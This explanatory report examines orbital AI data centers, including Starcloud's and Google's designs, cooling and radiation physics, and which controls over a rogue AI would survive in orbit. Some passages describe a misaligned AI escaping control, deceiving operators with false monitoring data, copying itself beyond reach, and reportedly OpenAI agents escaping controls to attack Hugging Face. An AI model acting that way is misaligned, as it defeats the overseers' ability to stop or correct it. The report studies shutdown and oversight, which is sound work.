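# Orbital data centers: how feasible they are and whether humans could still control them

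## What an orbital data center is, and what controls exist over one on the ground

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a linked group of satellites, that carries AI chips and powers them with its own solar panels. It does the work of a data center on Earth, a building full of servers that draws electricity from the grid or its own power plant. The idea became an industry project in late 2025, when Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly its own AI chips. Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* reported that around the same time the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia H100, a chip of the kind that trains and runs large AI models. SpaceX applied in early 2026 to operate up to a million data center satellites, and China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has twelve satellites operating. The computing hardware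 in orbit is still tiny in scale. Starcloud's H100 draws less than a kilowatt, while a large AI site on the ground draws hundreds of thousands of kilowatts.

### The satellites and their orbit

An orbital data center uses ordinary AI chips or close variants of them. The body of each satellite houses the chips, steers the satellite and distributes power. Solar panels and radiators extend from the body. The solar panels collect energy, and the radiators shed heat. A vacuum has no air to blow over a hot chip, so a loop of fluid carries the heat to the radiators, which give it off as infrared light. The usual engineering objection to orbital data centers is how large the radiators must be. Lasers connect the satellites to one another. The ground segment, meaning the antennas, control rooms and networks on Earth, carries the operator's commands up and the customers' answers down, with a delay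 of a few milliseconds each way.

Nobody can repair the hardware in an orbital data center, so a dead chip can't be replaced as it would be on the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by a research group that works on AI strategy, assumes that about 9% of the chips in orbit fail each year. At that rate, 0.91⁵, or 62%, of the original computing power remains after five years, and the panels and radiators that served the dead chips sit unused.

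Engineers have proposed two ways to arrange the hardware. SpaceX, Google and Blue Origin favor a constellation, a fleet of separate satellites that exchange data by laser. Starcloud's long-term design is a station with a central spine and docking ports, to which rockets would bring computing modules of roughly 40 megawatts each. Cables could connect the modules, so they wouldn't need laser links, but the station would require assembly in space on a scale that no one has tried.

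Most proposals of either kind choose a dawn-dusk orbit, which keeps a satellite in sunlight almost all the time. An ordinary satellite a few hundred kilometers up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and can spend a third of each lap in the Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit is a type of sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of such an orbit. At the right tilt, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, the same rate at which the Earth moves around the Sun, so the orbit keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the plane follows the line between day and night, so the satellite passes over dawn on one side of the planet and dusk on the other. Forethought estimates that with nearly constant sunlight and no weather, a panel there yields three to five times as much energy as the same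 panel at a good site on the ground.

### Training and inference

Such satellites would be better suited to running a finished model, called inference, than to training one. In training, thousands of chips each work on a share of the data and must combine their results at every step before any of them can continue, so the links between them have to be extremely fast. Today's commercial laser links between satellites carry about 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, which Forethought considers orders of magnitude too little. Inference requests are independent of each other, so a satellite with a modest number of chips can answer its own share of them.

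For these reasons Forethought expects orbital data centers to do only inference, at least early on. They could still sustain an AI system that has slipped out of its operators' control, because such a system is already trained and needs only inference to keep running. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it.

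### Why companies want to leave the ground

The main motive for putting data centers in orbit is electricity. Data centers will account for nearly half of the growth in US power demand up to 2030, according to Scientific American, and the grid cannot connect them quickly. In many US regions, the wait for a connection reaches five years. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has applications from large users for more than 233 gigawatts, according to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), an alert from the law firm White & Case. Forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030, so much of that queue will never be built, but serious projects still have to wait in it. In August 2026, the state's governor ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT postponed the next round of connection studies until the audit is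 finished.

Developers who tire of waiting build their own power plants, usually with gas turbines, which are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Local opposition had also blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US data center projects by mid-2025, according to one industry tracker.

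Satellites avoid most of this. A factory can build them on a schedule, and the builder deals mainly with two federal agencies, one for launches and one for radio frequencies, instead of new local authorities at every site. Leicht (2026), who writes on AI policy, argues that the industry, which is unpopular, would also like to be out of reach of whoever controls a data center's power, because that control lets them make demands about the AI inside it.

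Constraints on building data centers on the ground raise costs and cause delays, but Forethought concludes that none is binding yet. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought its Memphis site online in 122 days with the help of on-site gas generators. The constraints give companies a reason to consider orbit, but justify moving there only if it is cheap, which it currently is not.

### Five controls over a data center on Earth

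The obstacles that annoy developers are also partly how other people control what they do. The five that matter here are the power supply, entry to the building, permits, the supply of chips, and law over the company. Some work much faster than others.

Cutting the power is the quickest control for an outsider to use. A 2025 Texas law lets utilities disconnect any new user of 75 megawatts or more when the grid is so short of power that they must cut customers off, and Utility Dive reports that such users must install shutoff equipment before they can connect. A data center that shares a connection with an existing power plant faces stricter terms. It must be able to cut its entire consumption within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, without compensation. In July 2026 the state's utility commission applied this rule to a planned 260-megawatt AI data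 center beside a wind farm, a project in which Google is a partner. The developers objected that stopping so abruptly could damage servers and destroy data. The commission answered, in effect, that they had accepted that risk in return for a faster connection.

Federal officials can move nearly as fast. On May 17, 2026, during a hot spell, PJM, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states, asked for emergency powers over data centers. The Secretary of Energy granted them the next day in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). The department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) notice shows that another request and order both came on September 1. But the orders let PJM tell data centers to run their own backup generators, so a data center that obeyed would have left the grid and kept computing. This gap in control is larger at the Texas wind-farm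 site, where the developers are also building 933 megawatts of gas turbines with no connection to the grid.

People already inside the building can act faster still. Large data centers have breakers and emergency power-off switches, meant for fires and electrical accidents, that the operator's staff can use in minutes. Everyone else needs the operator's cooperation, a court order or force. Colgan and colleagues think that if the firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. A government would also have to know which building to enter.

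Towns, counties and states control permits, which are strongest before construction starts, when a refusal can stop a project for years. They are weak against a site that is already running. New Jersey fined a data center in Vineland $1.1 million in September 2026, reportedly a record, after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*). The fine would buy about 43 kilowatts of computing hardware at the $25.6 billion per gigawatt that Forethought assumes.

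National governments can ban chip exports, and the few firms that make chips also control their supply. These controls apply only to chips that have not yet shipped. They eventually affect running data centers too, because chips fail or become outdated and operators replace them every five or six years, but a government could not use them to shut a system down immediately.

Law over the company is the broadest of the five controls and the one that legislators are trying to speed up. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House on July 23, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop a model after a serious incident, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or unintended conduct that kills ten people. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The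 bill sets a penalty of up to $20 million for each day of defiance, after notice and a hearing. An order achieves little, however, if copies of the model are running on machines that the company does not control. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals in general settle who should decide on a shutdown but neglect how anyone would carry it out.

### Electricity as a check on a misaligned AI

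Discussions of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend, often turn to the power supply, because people can switch off a system that depends on the grid without understanding it. A utility worker needs to know only the data center's address to cut its power by opening a breaker at a substation. Stopping the system through software requires someone who has noticed what it is doing, still has valid credentials and can trust what the monitoring screens show.

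Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation. The developer notices the problem, then cuts the system's network access and revokes its credentials, then shuts down the model. If that fails, the data center's operator shuts down the facility, or the authorities compel network companies to disconnect it. Cutting the power comes last because it is the crudest and costliest step. They add that a capable system could make the earlier steps fail by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order, or by sending them false monitoring data. So the case for a physical switch rests on its independence, since an AI that corrupted every log in the building would still not control the substation.

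The same paper nevertheless calls grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". According to the paper, no federal or state official in the US can currently cut an escaped system's power quickly and lawfully, and in two recent events backup generators kept data centers running after they lost grid power. A system might also copy itself elsewhere before anyone acted. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI runs across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. OpenAI, whose agents escaped their controls this year and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would again make shutdown depend on software.

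These objections are strong, and they rule out a simple off switch, but a narrower version of the argument survives. Colgan and colleagues are considering a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can locate, and in that case control over the power supply still matters. Backup generators can keep a data center on the ground running for a while without the grid, but they burn fuel that people have to deliver, so it cannot run for long without human help.

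A solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit needs no deliveries, but how much that matters depends first on whether compute moves to orbit at scale. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of compute before 2030 but finds it credible that much of the new construction could be in space during the 2030s, leaving aside the possibility that AI transforms the economy before then. Leicht, who takes the economics largely on trust, expects the shift to begin around 2030.

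The other question is which of the five controls would still work in orbit. Leicht argues that American law would still bind American companies, but the government would lose most of its practical means of reaching chips already in orbit. On this view, it would have to choose between shooting down its own industry's satellites and hoping that the company obeys a court. Whether the choice would be that stark depends on who can command the satellites from the ground and on what the companies build into them before launch.

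## Starcloud: one Nvidia GPU in orbit, and the problem of heat

Starcloud, a start-up in Redmond, Washington, was the first company to put a data-center GPU, the most common type of AI chip, into orbit. Its record is some of the best evidence so far on whether such chips work in space, and its plans are a useful example of the problem of cooling them.

Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded the company in January 2024 as Lumen Orbit. They started from an older idea, solar power stations in space that would beam electricity to the ground. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a Sequoia Capital interview, Johnston explained that such a station loses most of its energy in transmission. Since much new power generation on Earth serves data centers, the founders proposed putting the data center in orbit with the panels.

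In September 2024, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston published *Why we should train AI in space*, which describes a 5-gigawatt data center with a solar array about 4 kilometers on each side. The chip containers along its central spine would all sit within a few hundred meters of one another to keep the links fast enough for training. They expected models such as GPT-6 to need a cluster of this size, which they thought the grid could not power. OpenAI has since trained its GPT-6 models on the ground.

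For a 40-megawatt cluster running for ten years, the white paper also estimates the costs that differ between the two locations at $167 million on land and $8.2 million in space. It assumes that one $5 million launch carries the whole cluster and that the servers cost the same in both places. But 40 megawatts of computing hardware costs about $1 billion at the price Forethought uses, so the saving is roughly 15% of the hardware cost, and much of it would disappear if chips failed faster in orbit.

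### What the first satellite did

Starcloud-1, the 60-kilogram satellite with the H100, launched on a SpaceX rocket in November 2025. The company says the chip has about 100 times the computing power of any earlier GPU in space. GeekWire reports that Starcloud used it to train NanoGPT, a language model small enough for a single GPU. The satellite also ran a model from Gemma, Google's family of small open models, which Johnston describes as a version of Gemini. According to ISS Tracker's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, he said at an industry event in spring 2026 that the chip had also analyzed radar images. Radar satellites collect far more data than they can quickly send down, so analyzing the images in orbit is useful even with one chip.

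Starcloud's satellite, launched in November 2025, showed for the first time that a data-center chip can survive a launch and do real work in orbit. Most other processors in orbit are low-power chips made for small devices, whereas Starcloud flew the kind used in data centers on Earth.

None of those jobs required the chip to run at full power around the clock for months, as chips in a commercial data center do. Johnston says the company has an enormous amount of telemetry on how the GPU behaves, but outsiders would need to see the temperatures, power draw and error rates in it to judge how close Starcloud-1 came to continuous service. With only one chip, the flight also could not test the links that a cluster needs to exchange data between chips. And a one-off satellite gives little idea of what computing in orbit would cost if a factory built thousands of them.

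It was also an easy test of cooling. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and about 1.1 square meters of surface at 60 °C can radiate that away. A small satellite's body has nearly that much surface. When a satellite doubles in every dimension, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so a large one packed with chips must unfold separate radiators.

### 88,000 satellites on paper, two on order

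In February 2026 Starcloud (2026) asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to 88,000 satellites. They would fly in dawn-dusk orbits between 600 and 850 kilometers up. According to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026), the FCC accepted the application for filing on March 13, a step that begins the review but does not grant approval. The company wants the fleet to supply 20 gigawatts of computing, or about 230 kilowatts per satellite.

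This design differs from the one in the white paper. The satellites would fly separately, and the company told the FCC that they would not dock or maneuver near one another. A future system that did so would need its own approval. The white paper's case was mainly about training, while the application puts more weight on inference for billions of users, which separate satellites can do.

Secure World Foundation's *Comments on Starcloud's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) points out that Starcloud had launched one demonstration satellite and was asking to launch 88,000, at a time when only about 15,000 active satellites were in low Earth orbit. The foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to approve the fleet in phases, with each expansion depending on demonstrated performance. Its main technical worry is that small risks add up across so many satellites.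 Starcloud promises at least a 99% chance of disposing of each satellite safely, but a 1% failure rate would leave 880 dead ones in a fleet of 88,000. The company is aiming for better than 99.9%, which would still leave up to 88.

In August 2026 Starcloud raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, which brought its total funding to $450 million. Nvidia, which sells Starcloud chips, joined as a new investor. The money will pay for launches and for production lines for a larger satellite, Starcloud-3. According to Dina's *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (2026), the company has yet to secure the launch capacity it wants, and SpaceX's Falcon 9, the rocket that most satellite companies rely on, retires in 2028.

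Starcloud-2 has not flown. In 2025 Starcloud advertised on its website that the satellite would be fully operational by 2026. In April 2026, according to Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite* (2026), it was due to launch in October with several GPUs and a large deployable radiator. By August the company had booked two 8-kilowatt Starcloud-2 satellites on shared flights in 2027. According to an early pitch, Y Combinator's *Data Centers in Space*, the company would launch a larger satellite every year until it reached gigawatt scale, but it will not launch one in 2026. A delay of about a year is ordinary for a space start-up, but the two satellites on order total 16 kilowatts, less than a millionth of the 20 gigawatts in the plan.

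### How large a radiator has to be

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a satellite that feeds its chips 1 megawatt must also radiate 1 megawatt. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power P that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect emitter, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

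If the radiator runs at 333 K (60 °C), it is cool enough to draw heat from the coolant, which must itself be cooler than the chips. Each face then emits 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴, or about 628 watts per square meter. A flat panel emits from both faces, so it sheds about 1,255 watts per square meter. Shedding 1 megawatt takes about 800 square meters of panel, roughly three tennis courts.

The solar panels need four times the area of the radiator. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, and a silicon cell with an efficiency of 22% turns 299 of them into electricity, so a megawatt takes about 3,300 square meters of cells. The panels also absorb a lot of sunlight that they do not convert, but they radiate that heat from their own faces, so the radiator has to handle only the heat from the chips.

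These 800 square meters are a best case, because a radiator also absorbs heat. The Earth emits infrared light, about 240 watts per square meter on average, and a surface that emits infrared well absorbs it equally well. The amount a radiator receives depends on how much of its view the Earth fills. For a radiator standing upright over the Earth, a reply in the discussion under Forethought's study gives fractions for the two faces that add up to 0.515 at an altitude of 550 kilometers and 0.388 at 1,000 kilometers. At 550 kilometers, each square meter of radiator absorbs 0.9 × 240 × 0.515, or about 111 watts.

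Direct sunlight matters more. A radiator turned edge-on to the Sun catches almost none, but Feilden and colleagues suggest mounting the radiators in line with the solar array, with one side in sunlight. A white coating that absorbs 20% of the sunlight would take in another 272 watts per square meter. Temperature also has a large effect, because emission is proportional to the fourth power of absolute temperature. A radiator at 20 °C emits only 60% as much heat as one at 60 °C.

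Together these give the following areas for 1 megawatt, in square meters:

| Radiator temperature | No absorbed heat | With the Earth's infrared | With sunlight on one white face too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 800 | 870 | 1,150 |
| 20 °C | 1,330 | 1,560 | 2,700 |

In the worst of these cases the radiator is more than three times as large as in the best, and about four-fifths the size of the solar cells. Feilden and colleagues claim that the radiators need less than half the area of the solar arrays, starting from a black plate at 20 °C that emits 838 watts per square meter from its two faces. The claim holds in every case in the table except the last, where a coating that absorbed only 9% of the sunlight would reduce the radiator from 2,700 square meters to about 1,900. Coatings darken in orbit, though, so a designer has to size the radiator for the end of its life. A black radiator facing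 the Sun at 60 °C would be useless because it would absorb more than it emits.

### The dispute is about mass

The radiators in the table are large, but smaller than the solar panels the satellite needs anyway, so their area doesn't support the criticism, often made, that cooling is the fatal obstacle to orbital data centers. The stronger criticism is about mass. A solar panel can be a thin film, while a conventional radiator needs pipes, fluid, pumps, and protection against small meteoroids that could puncture it.

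The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought, which estimates that new designs could reach 170 to 360. A kilowatt of computing would need about 77 kilograms of radiator with the station's technology and about 3 to 6 kilograms with the new designs. The station's radiators shed less heat partly because its cooling loops run only a few degrees above freezing, and a surface that cold emits less than half as much as one at 60 °C. Much of the remaining improvement, a factor of roughly 6 to 13, has to come from lighter construction. The estimate is an engineering projection, since no one has flown such a radiator at scale.

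This difference determines whether the white paper's plan is possible. At the white paper's price of $30 per kilogram, its $5 million launch would carry about 167 tonnes. For a 40-megawatt cluster, that allows 4.2 kilograms per kilowatt for the chips, panels and radiators combined. Forethought's lightest radiators alone would use two-thirds of this allowance, and its heaviest would exceed it. Radiators built with the station's technology would take about 18 such launches for one cluster.

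Starcloud's later figures imply more mass per kilowatt than the white paper allows. Its *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, attached to its FCC application, gives the satellite's average cross-section as 0.221 square meters per kilogram. Under the formula used to calculate that average, the satellite's largest face can have at most twice this area, or 0.44 square meters per kilogram. Even if solar cells with 22% efficiency covered that whole face, they would produce about 130 watts per kilogram, so the satellite must weigh at least 7.5 kilograms per kilowatt. Trend Hunter gives Starcloud-3 as 200 kilowatts and three tonnes, or 15 kilograms per kilowatt, more than three times the white paper's allowance.

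Fifteen kilograms per kilowatt leaves room for cooling. At that ratio, a 200-kilowatt satellite would weigh three tonnes, and radiators within Forethought's range would account for 560 to 1,180 kilograms of that, a large but feasible share. Radiators built with the station's technology would weigh 15 tonnes. Whether the heavier satellite can still make money depends mostly on the price of launch.

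Starcloud-2 should be the first real test. At 8 kilowatts, each satellite needs about 7 square meters of radiator at 60 °C, or about 12 at 20 °C, if the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun. Starcloud-3 will need far more, but even the smaller radiator would have to unfold, circulate fluid and run for years without repair. One or two years of operation would test the mass estimates better than any calculation can.

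### Chips on the back of the solar panels

A designer can also do without a separate radiator by mounting the chips on the back of the solar panels, so that each panel sheds the heat of its own chips. The panel's temperature hardly depends on whether the chips are running. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight takes in about 1,225 watts per square meter. All of this energy becomes heat in the panel even when the chips are running, because they turn the electricity from the cells back into heat. With an emissivity of 0.9 on both faces, the panel settles at 331 K, or 58 °C, whether the chips are on or off. Infrared from the Earth raises this to about 65 °C.

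The panels double as radiators, which saves the mass of separate ones, and a meteoroid that goes through one spot might destroy a single chip instead of draining a cooling loop. The drawbacks come from spreading the chips out. Each square meter supports about 300 watts, so one H100 needs 2.3 square meters of panel, and heat from a chip of about 8 square centimeters has to spread across all of it. The chip is always hotter than the panel behind it, so a panel at 65 °C leaves little margin before the chip has to slow down. Silicon cells also lose some efficiency when they run hot. Neighboring chips sit about a meter and a half apart, and a single megawatt of them covers thousands of square meters. Inference on modest models could tolerate those distances, but training would suffer.

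### Cutting the power on board

Starcloud's filings are also relevant to whether people could stop such a satellite. Starcloud told the FCC that the computers draw their power straight from the solar arrays, and that the batteries serve only the satellite's low-power systems during rare eclipses. The computers would therefore stop as soon as the satellite turned its panels away from the Sun. The design also includes an electronic switch that disconnects the panels at the end of the mission, as debris rules require. Because pumps move the coolant, chips at full load would soon overheat if the pumps stopped.

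Each of these would stop the computing and leave the satellite intact, which is gentler than a utility opening a breaker at a substation. But each works only if the satellite carries out a command, so unlike a substation breaker, each depends on the software on board.

Such a command would also have few routes to the satellites. Starcloud plans to send nearly all its traffic through other companies' laser networks, such as SpaceX's Starlink and Amazon's Leo, which would pass it to their own ground stations. Those companies could cut the satellites off from their users without Starcloud's consent. Starcloud's advertisement for Starcloud-2 promised cloud computing "fully independent of Earth", but under this plan nearly all traffic would depend on ground stations. Cutting the link would not switch off the chips, and it would block the operator's usual way of commanding them. The application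 says that satellites "may" carry a backup radio for commands.

Starcloud calculates that a satellite at 850 kilometers would take 16.2 years to fall out of orbit if it stopped responding altogether. Its chips would probably fail or lose solar power long before then, but nobody on the ground could control when that happened.

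## Google's Project Suncatcher: from a paper design to four chips in orbit

Starcloud-1 carried a single chip, so it could not test whether chips on different satellites can work together as one computer. Google took on that problem in Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes clusters of small satellites that fly within about a kilometer of one another and exchange data by laser. The satellites carry Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers. Google published the design in November 2025 with the results of two laboratory tests, and launched a first satellite with four TPUs in October 2026. It has not yet tested the new parts of the design, the laser links and formation flying, in orbit.

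### A cluster of 81 satellites

The researchers' example has 81 satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit 650 kilometers up. They form a flat oval about two kilometers long and one kilometer wide, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. The oval lies in the plane of the orbit, which roughly faces the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit, so the satellites do not shade one another.

Google has not settled how many chips each satellite would carry. For scale, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the solar panels of a Starlink v2 mini, one of SpaceX's internet satellites, produce about 28 kilowatts. A cluster of 81 satellites with that much power each would produce 2.3 megawatts, on the order of 1% of the power of a large AI site on the ground. A gigawatt would take about 440 such clusters, or 36,000 satellites.

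The researchers decided against a single large station like the one in Starcloud's white paper, partly because its structure would add mass and the station would be harder to steer away from debris.

Google's researchers calculate that a solar panel in orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one on the ground at mid-latitude. Forethought's estimate of three to five times is lower because it compares orbit with a good site on the ground.

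### Why the satellites have to fly so close

In Google's data centers, each TPU exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second with other chips. For comparable performance in orbit, the design needs about 10 terabits per second on each link between satellites, a hundred times what the best commercial laser links carry.

The difficulty is how little light arrives. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a telescope of fixed size catches less of it the farther away it is. Beyond a few kilometers, the received power P falls with the square of the distance d:

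P ∝ 1/d²

A receiver needs a minimum number of photons to read each bit, so the achievable data rate falls in proportion to the received power. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the example of a 5-watt laser and telescopes 10 centimeters wide. After 5,000 kilometers, the beam is at least 190 meters across and the receiving telescope catches at most 1.6 microwatts.

The kind of equipment data centers already use can send 24 wavelengths of infrared light down one beam, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second. The receiver needs about 240 microwatts for this, 150 times what arrives over 5,000 kilometers. Because received power falls with the square of distance, the satellites have to be about 12 times closer, or roughly 400 kilometers apart. Google's researchers put the limit at about 300 kilometers.

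So a 10-terabit link does not by itself require satellites to fly within a kilometer of one another. The shorter distance allows still more bandwidth, because a beam that has only a short way to go can be narrow, and several narrow beams fit side by side in one telescope. A beam of radius a and wavelength λ stays narrow over a distance of about

L = πa²/λ

For a radius of 5 centimeters and a wavelength of 1.55 micrometers, L is about 5 kilometers. Halving the radius cuts L to a quarter, so at 1.25 kilometers four beams fit in the space of one, and at 320 meters sixteen do. Each beam carries 9.6 terabits per second, so sixteen would carry about 150.

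Flying the satellites close together also shortens the communication delay between them. Light takes a millisecond to cross 300 kilometers and less than a microsecond to cross 200 meters. This matters in training, where chips sit idle if each exchange of data is delayed.

Google has tested part of this in the laboratory, using off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits per second each way between one pair of transceivers across a short gap. The total of 1.6 terabits per second is about a sixth of what the design needs. The test showed that data-center equipment can work without a fiber, but both ends stood still on a bench. In orbit, the satellites move relative to each other, and each laser has to stay on target. Over 5 kilometers, that requires pointing accurate to about a microradian, or 5 millimeters at the far end. Google's researchers note that commercial laser terminals already point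 this accurately over thousands of kilometers.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a rival design without lasers between satellites. It uses one long satellite, in which copper carries 800 gigabits per second over half a meter. This avoids formation flying but limits each computer to what fits on one satellite. The paper credits Google with confirming that links above a terabit per second are feasible at kilometer range. Google's bench test did not cover that range, though, so the claim is based on its calculations.

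### How the formation holds together

The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends on the size of its orbit, so satellites cannot simply fly side by side like aircraft. A satellite in a circular orbit 100 meters above its neighbor's would fall about 940 meters behind each time around the Earth.

The solution is to give every satellite an orbit of the same length, so that all of them take exactly the same time, but to make the orbits slightly elliptical, each stretched in a different direction. The outermost satellite in Google's example swings between 500 meters above the center of the cluster and 500 meters below it. When it is low it moves faster and gets ahead, and when it is high it falls back. Under the Hill–Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, the standard approximation for motion close to a circular orbit, its height x above the center and its lead y in the direction of travel are

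x = A cos(nt), y = −2A sin(nt)

Here A is 500 meters, t is time and n is the rate at which the cluster circles the Earth, in radians per second. The satellite traces an oval, twice as long as it is tall, around the center. Its distance from the center is A√(1 + 3 sin²(nt)), which varies between A and 2A and peaks twice per lap. A formula of the same form gives the distance between any two satellites in the flat cluster, so the gap between neighbors varies between about 100 and 200 meters.

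If the Earth were a perfect sphere and nothing else disturbed the satellites, this pattern would repeat forever without any fuel. The Earth's equatorial bulge, which makes dawn-dusk orbits possible, also slowly distorts the cluster. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that changing the ratio of the oval slightly, from 2:1 to 2:1.0037, removes most of the distortion. For each kilometer between a satellite and the center, its thrusters would then have to change its speed by less than 3 meters per second a year, a small correction for a satellite traveling at about 7.5 kilometers per second. Thin air also slows some satellites more than others, and the control software needs precise positions for all of them. The researchers propose to train that software with the gradient methods used to train neural networks.

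This is good evidence that orbital mechanics allows such a formation, but weaker evidence that an operator could run one safely, because the simulation assumes that all 81 satellites work perfectly. If 1% of them failed and could not be steered away, as Starcloud's disposal target would allow, the cluster would have on average about one dead satellite drifting among neighbors 100 meters away. The researchers mention this kind of risk briefly and suggest that each satellite could also swing from side to side, out of the plane, to keep the paths apart. In a larger cluster, satellites that left the plane might shade one another, and the researchers note that satellites flying close together can also block the heat that others radiate.

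### The proton beam test

Radiation affects chips in two ways. The first is gradual damage, which depends on the total dose, the energy that a chip absorbs over its life. The dose is measured in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram. As it grows, charge builds up in the chip's insulating layers until the transistors stop working properly. The second is a single-event error, which happens when one particle passes through the chip and leaves a trail of charge that flips a bit, for example from 0 to 1. This doesn't damage the chip, but the number it was working with is now wrong.

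Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum would limit the radiation dose in the planned orbit to about 150 rads per year, or 750 rads over a five-year mission. That much aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a designer would shield only the electronics.

To test whether a TPU could tolerate this, the researchers took a standard server with Trillium chips, a recent TPU generation, to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. A beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons hit the chips while they ran software. Some programs stressed the memory, some stressed the processor, and some ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. At full strength, the beam delivered 1,000 rads per minute, which gave a chip five years' worth of radiation in 45 seconds.

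The fast memory stacked next to the TPU's processor was the weakest part. It began to show irregularities after 2,000 rads, 2.7 times the five-year dose. The other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tried and 20 times the five-year dose. The accumulated dose caused no permanent chip failures.

This is the most reassuring result in the paper, since Google built Trillium for ordinary data centers and did not harden it. But only one chip received the full 15,000 rads. A proton beam also does not reproduce the heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, which are rarer than protons but leave a much denser trail of charge. A few minutes in a beam cannot show how a chip ages over years of heating and cooling in a vacuum.

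### Errors in inference and in training

Single-event errors are the bigger problem. The most common is silent data corruption, a wrong result that nothing flags, which the researchers measured about once per 17 rads. Memory errors that the chip detected but could not correct occurred about once per 44 rads and stopped the running program. The whole chip crashed only once per 5,000 rads. The table converts these rates to 150 rads per year, for one chip and for 10,000 chips working together.

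| Type of error | One chip in orbit | 10,000 chips in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 9 a year | one every 6 minutes |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 3.4 a year | one every 15 minutes |
| Crash of the chip | one every 33 years | one every 29 hours |

Radiation also crashes the server that feeds the chips. The researchers estimate one crash per 450 rads for its processor and one per 400 for its memory, or roughly one every three years for each.

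These rates are tolerable for inference. The researchers estimate that a chip answering one request per second would corrupt about one answer in 3 million. A corrupted answer affects only the person who asked for it. When a memory error stops the chip, the operator restarts it or sends the request elsewhere.

In training, a memory error on one chip can stop all the others until the operator restarts the run from a saved copy, and with 10,000 chips this would happen about four times an hour. Silent errors, which don't stop the run, are harder to deal with. A wrong number from one chip goes into the combined result that every chip uses in the next step. Many such errors would do no harm, but the output doesn't show which ones did. Silent errors also happen on the ground, and software can catch some of them by repeating or checking calculations, which uses extra computing power. Agüera y Arcas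 and colleagues conclude that the effect on training needs further study.

The radiation results therefore favor inference, while the formation is useful mainly for training. If Google uses Suncatcher mostly for inference on models that fit on one satellite, it could skip the close formation, which is the hardest part of the design, and fly the satellites far apart, as Starcloud plans to. Training large models in orbit would require both the formation and a remedy for the radiation errors. The researchers also cite training methods that need less communication as a way to tolerate network faults. If those methods worked well enough, even training might not require satellites to fly so close together.

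### Four chips in a satellite the size of a refrigerator

Google built its first prototype satellite with Planet, which operates Earth-imaging satellites. The prototype launched from California on October 1, 2026, on a SpaceX rocket that also carried other customers' satellites. Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) reported the next day that Google had made contact with the satellite and that it was working as expected.

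The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs and about a kilowatt of solar power. Before launch, the team shook it along all three axes to simulate a rocket's vibration. Individual components can experience 50 to 100 times the force of gravity during the ascent (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The experiments should last about a year.

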